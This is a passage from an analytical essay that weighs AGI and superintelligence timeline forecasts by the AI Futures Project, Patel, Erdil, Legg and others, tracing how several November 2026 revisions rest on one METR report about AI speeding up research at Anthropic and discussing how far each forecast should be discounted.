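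The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only a slight change. In November, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved much earlier, from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

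The December revision is evidence that campaigning doesn't dictate the group's dates, because the members published a later forecast even though newspapers would report it as a retreat and it gave their opponents an easy argument. The revision is less informative about selection, because people who joined because they expected AGI early can revise their dates honestly in both directions and still start from an earlier date than most informed people would choose.

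The November revision also shows how much these dates depend on the model behind them. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues then calculated that METR's report on Anthropic implied a speedup of that size.

Somebody who fully trusted the August model should have doubted METR's estimate. Suppose METR would certainly report a speed-up that large if it was real, and had a 10% chance of reporting one by mistake. Starting from 4%, the probability that it was real would be

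0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 29%

Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was wrong and looked for the fault. That was reasonable, since they had other signs of rapid progress and models like this deserve little trust. But they couldn't confidently identify the fault, and part of the new forecast comes from the same model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate.

Patel has moved further. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalls spending a year and a half as one of the main people arguing that AI models' poor ability to learn on the job was holding them back. Abandoning a position you are known for is usually uncomfortable, which makes the change more credible. But a dramatic change of mind also makes a good episode, so a podcaster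 has more to gain from one than a civil servant does.

Erdil's timelines have also shortened. He used to argue for several decades, and his current date, 2040, is 14 years away. Legg's date stayed at about 2028 from 2011 to 2023, so it can't have been a response to the progress that shortened the others' timelines.

### One report behind several revisions

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November. The AI Futures Project's update followed on 10 November and Patel's essay on 13 November. A reader who saw the update and the essay, along with other posts expressing alarm in those two weeks, could easily have thought that many experts had independently reached the same conclusion.

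Lifland and colleagues call the METR report the biggest single source for their revision. Patel cites it first in his list of evidence. The day after the report came out, Ajeya Cotra used it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to argue that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation or see the unredacted report.

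The forecasters also helped each other. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a member of the AI Futures Project, for working with him on significant parts of the research and writing. If the errors in these three forecasts have a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess, they are equivalent to about 1.25 independent forecasts under the formula for correlated opinions.

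The report's weaknesses affect everyone who relied on it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the report's main measurement, which is that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their previous rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out that the measurement uses Anthropic's own index of AI ability instead of the better-known public one. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though Rodriguez notes that the public version leaves out most of the reasoning.

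The uncertainty makes a big difference to the 1.7. One way to get that number is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74. Applying the same calculation to the ends of METR's wider range, 1.3 and 3, gives about 1.2 and 2.4. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a fifth, and there would be much less reason to move a forecast by three years.

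The AI Futures Project checked its result with several methods, whose central dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods use Anthropic's data in some form, so they are not fully independent. One extrapolates Anthropic employees' estimates of how much more productive AI makes them, which Lifland and colleagues warn may be too optimistic. According to The Indian Express, staff using the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive.

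Patel's evidence was partly separate. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes an October interview in which he already thought AI that could match humans at all mental work was a couple of years away. The interview took place three weeks before the METR report, so the report can't have caused that view. But he also described an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months and wouldn't say why. The employee had probably seen some of the same internal results that METR later studied, so a reader who counts both the employee's forecast and the report may be counting the same evidence about Anthropic's models twice.

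The mathematics is much easier for outsiders to judge. Patel was impressed that AI had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research is even better suited to this kind of progress, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes its models better and can test thousands of changes without a new theory. Anyone can check the proofs and dispute his comparison between mathematics and AI research. For example, testing a training method may take weeks of expensive computing, whereas a computer can check many proofs cheaply.

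He also cites OpenAI's figures, which don't depend on Anthropic. Over the summer, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000. This shows that they found the agents useful, but not how much faster their research went.

The November revisions rest on roughly three bodies of evidence: Anthropic's internal data, OpenAI's internal data, and public results in mathematics and on tests. Treating these as three pieces of evidence is better than counting each worried forecaster separately or dismissing them all as one group repeating itself.

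### Accepting the report and still expecting a later date

Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but says in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that the AI Futures Project's conclusion does not follow from METR's report. That report is about automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this could happen soon, but they expect AI to need data from other fields before it can beat experts there, a step METR did not study.

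Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. The METR report moved him strongly toward expecting automated AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back progress later, even if it hasn't yet.

The forecast depends heavily on this second step. Suppose "probably in 2027" means a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year, and the chance of AI beating experts at everything before 2028 is 50%, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. If AI can't reach the second step without the first, the chance that it reaches the second by the end of 2027, given that it has reached the first, is 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%. A critic who accepts the 70% but gives the second step only a 20% chance would put the chance of AI reaching both at 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%.

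That is within Erdil's range, although his estimate covers three years instead of one. He told Patel that he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed amount of computing power. So he could accept everything METR found at Anthropic without changing his forecast much.

### Which forecasts to discount

The AI Futures Project's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher should be moved modestly later. The group attracts people who expect AGI soon, its largest piece of evidence is mostly hidden, and it published quickly and warned of possible errors. The December revision makes a further adjustment for campaigning hard to justify. Zvi, who agrees with the group about the danger, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and a correction of about that size seems reasonable. The 35–65% forecast for AI that beats experts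 at everything needs a larger correction because it also depends on the second step.

Outsiders can check part of the case without trusting Anthropic. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models and found very rapid improvement on tasks with checkable answers. Naam, however, uses OpenAI's records of real research work. In those records, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had predicted. The evidence of fast progress on tests therefore holds up even after discounting Anthropic's claims, but it is less clear that research as a whole is speeding up as much. The milestone itself will be hard to check, since only a company's managers know whether they would rather fire their researchers or give up their AI.

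Patel's forecast needs a smaller discount for bias than for overlap with other forecasts. He gave up a well-known position to make it, and his sponsors don't explain the change. But a reader who has already moved toward the AI Futures Project's date should move only a little further because of Patel, mainly for the argument from mathematics. He also predicts much the same event for 2030 rather than 2027, so it would be a mistake to quote him as another person predicting superintelligence next year.

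Legg's 2028 forecast warrants some adjustment toward a later date because founders of AGI companies are a strongly selected group, but it needs no adjustment for Google's money. People will soon be able to check the forecast, and its low bar makes that easier. Hassabis's "close at hand" can't be adjusted because it doesn't include a number.

A rule that adds years to every forecast from the AI industry would push Erdil's 2040 forecast even later, which nothing in his record supports. If his date needs correcting, it should probably be earlier, because he was publicly known for long timelines and people with such timelines have tended to underestimate recent progress. The correction should be small, since he has already shortened his timeline a lot.

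He has also made predictions that anyone can check by the end of 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo would presumably expect at least as much, so if these predictions came true, we still wouldn't know which of them is right about superintelligence. We would learn more if they failed, because even the forecaster with the latest date in this group would have expected too much.
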